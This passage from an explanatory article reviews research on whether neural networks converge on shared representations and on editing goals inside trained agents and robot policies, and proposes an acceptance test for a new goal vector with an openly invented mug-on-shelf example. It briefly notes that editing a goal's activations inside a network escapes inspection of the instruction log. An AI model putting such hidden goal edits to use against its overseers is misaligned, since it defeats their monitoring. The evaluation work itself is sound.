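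A larger collection of pictures makes the test harder. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the number of neighbours at ten and found that the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but the drop suggests that the networks share only coarse categories. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours in both networks are the only other cars available. In a large one, its neighbours may be cars in the same pose in the image network, but captions about the same model of car in the language network.

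*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) reports more favourable results, finding that better language models do match image networks more closely if the captions are informative. On two sets of human-written captions, the overlap exceeded 0.3, which is higher than between CLIP's own image and text networks. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data reach about 0.5.

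*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for convergence, because it changes one network's output using a vector from another. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction inside a network that most increases its tendency to output that word. They then used 1,446 words, not including "elephant" and "dog", to fit a single rotation between the directions in two networks. They took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model and rotated it into a model that describes images. When they added the result to the encoding of a photograph of a dog, the second model answered "elephant". Similar rotations worked between language models and image classifiers that had never received any text.

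Murphy and Brostow compare directions for single words, whereas Gröger and colleagues compare whole pictures with whole captions. This difference may explain why Murphy and Brostow find a match under rotation, which preserves distances, while Gröger and colleagues find that distances don't agree. The match is also only approximate. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that alignment weakens and the advantage of larger models fades as researchers require closer agreement in similarity.

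An operator can probably expect concepts like "dog" and "elephant" to have counterparts in a capable network. But a robot's goal often depends on an object's pose or exact position, where the evidence for convergence is weakest. A scoring rule based on distance also relies on distances that Gröger and colleagues found do not agree across networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models which represent their inputs alike can still diverge in later processing, so a shared encoding of the goal wouldn't guarantee shared behaviour.

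*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the disjunction problem to argue that similarity between internal structures doesn't determine what they represent. If a network responds in the same way to cups and to boxes labelled "cup", its internal state might represent cups and be mistaken about the boxes, or it might correctly represent "cup or labelled box". Finding the same response in a second network doesn't settle which reading is right. An operator can avoid the philosophical question by testing whether the agent accepts a labelled box in place of a cup.

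### Editing goals inside a trained agent

*Searching for Goals* tried Wentworth's proposal on a small agent with no goal input. The agent has about 5 million weights and had trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft that rewards achievements such as crafting tools.

The researchers first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several plausible goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's raw observations were just as accurate, because its surroundings and inventory often make the best next move obvious. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the activations contained a separate goal. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors also did not make it pursue other goals.

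They had more success editing the weights. They trained copies of the agent further with altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. Then they copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to perform as well as the retrained copy under the altered reward.

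The researchers conclude that people can at least partly redirect the agent's reflexes, but that it has no long-range reasoning to direct toward a new goal. The transplanted weights probably strengthened immediate associations, such as collecting coal when it is nearby. Different goals also seemed to have their own weights, so the researchers found no shared place in the network where they could write an arbitrary goal.

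This fits Shah's expectation, but the study covered only one small agent. Linear probes could also have missed a goal encoded in some other way. The researchers think agents built on language models may have learned concepts for almost any goal. The study provides little evidence about RoboJEPA, whose search and goal input were built in by design.

In robot policies that do take a goal, an edit can change the movement without bringing the robot closer to the new goal. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced some of a policy's internal representations with those from a run with a different instruction, keeping the camera images and random noise the same. It measured how much the commanded movement changed and whether the movement now favoured the other instruction's target. The commands did change, so measuring only the size of the change could have made the edit look successful, but the exploratory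 test did not establish a useful transfer of the goal.

*Editing the Goal* (2026) alters the activations at the goal word inside π0.5 without changing the instruction text. An operator who inspected only the instruction wouldn't notice the edit, so a log of goal inputs is evidence about the agent's goal only if nothing has altered the goal inside the network.

### An acceptance test for a new goal

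Anyone who knows what a goal vector denotes should be able to change it and predict the result. Editing the vector is a stricter test of this knowledge than watching the agent succeed. The maze robot with random goal codes would pass any test of its usual goals, but nobody could give it a new goal by slightly adjusting a code.

The test goes as follows:

1. State the intended set in terms that people can check without the agent, such as "the mug is upright on the lower shelf", and list the things that don't matter.
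2. Collect test states and label each one as inside or outside the intended set before computing any scores. Include states that differ in one factor, known false matches and scenes unlike the training data.
3. Edit the goal, for example by encoding a new photograph or changing the vector directly.
4. Write down which test states the agent should now count as reaching the goal. If the planner only ranks states, fix a cut-off first.
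5. Compute the agent's own score for every test state. Count the wrong inclusions, which are states that the agent accepts but shouldn't, and the omissions, which are states that it should accept but doesn't.
6. Run the agent from many starting points, then compare the states it ends in with the same sets.

The starting points for step 6 matter because a correct first move is no evidence that the edit worked if the old and new goals both call for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) moved the goal in a grid and tested the edit only where the old and new positions had no best action in common. It also used only cases that the model handled correctly before the edit, so a failure couldn't come from general incompetence.

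It also helps to record the agent's route. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent headed for the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. It often reached the true goal after this detour, so the success rate alone would not have shown that the wrong states attracted it.

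The numbers in this example are invented. A robot's current goal is a mug on the upper shelf, and an operator wants the mug upright on the lower shelf, with the arm in any position. For the first edit, the operator photographs the mug in place with the arm parked on the left, and encodes the photo. They label 30 of 100 test states as intended and predict that the agent will accept exactly those 30. They then run the agent once from each of the other 70.

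| | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Test states in the intended set | 30 | 28 |
| Test states that the agent accepts | 34 | 27 |
| Wrong inclusions | 10 | 0 |
| Omissions | 6 | 1 |
| Runs from outside the intended set | 70 | 72 |
| Runs that end in the intended set | 41 | 61 |
| Runs that end in a wrong inclusion | 21 | 3 |
| Runs that end anywhere else | 8 | 8 |

The operator's first prediction is right for 84 of the 100 states. Predicting that the agent would accept none of them would have been right for 66, so the operator should report wrong inclusions and omissions separately. The errors also indicate that the prediction gives too much weight to the arm's position. In nine of the ten wrong inclusions, the arm is parked on the left but the mug is still on the upper shelf. In five of the six omissions, the mug is in place but the arm is somewhere else.

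Suppose a colleague had already measured how strongly the arm and the mug affect the score, and predicted that the agent would accept 33 states. The agent accepts 32 of them, plus two that the colleague missed. On these states, the colleague, unlike the operator, can claim to know what the vector denotes. But neither should use the vector, because it denotes the wrong goal.

For the second edit, the operator encodes five photographs with the arm in different places, scores each state by its distance to the closest encoding, and tightens the tolerance. They test this on 100 new states, because the old ones guided the repair and would overstate how well it works. The agent now accepts 27 of the 28 intended states and no others.

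The runs still reveal a fault, because three of them end with the mug lying on its side on the lower shelf and the agent accepts those states. None of the 100 test states included a fallen mug, but the robot can easily knock one over. The other eight failures end in states that score badly, so they don't count against the goal vector.

Suppose the operator adds fallen mugs to the test, edits the goal again and finds no errors in 100 new states, 70 of them unwanted. None of the agent's runs ends in a state that the goal wrongly accepts either. If the states are an independent random sample, the operator can be 95% confident that the goal wrongly accepts less than about 4% of unwanted states of this kind. A goal that wrongly accepted 1% of them would still pass this part of the test about half the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the operator would need about 300 unwanted states with no errors.

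The operator can therefore claim to know how the agent scores states like the ones they sampled, with this encoder and scoring rule. The claim doesn't cover another room, a retrained encoder or rare states that only a long search would find. If one edit passes, that is also weak evidence that the next will, because in LeWorldModel the same movement of a block can shift the vector in different directions depending on where the block starts.

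The test also does not check whether the intended set is right. If the operator forgot to say that the mug must be empty, they will have labelled states with a full mug as correct, and the agent will pass the test by accepting them.
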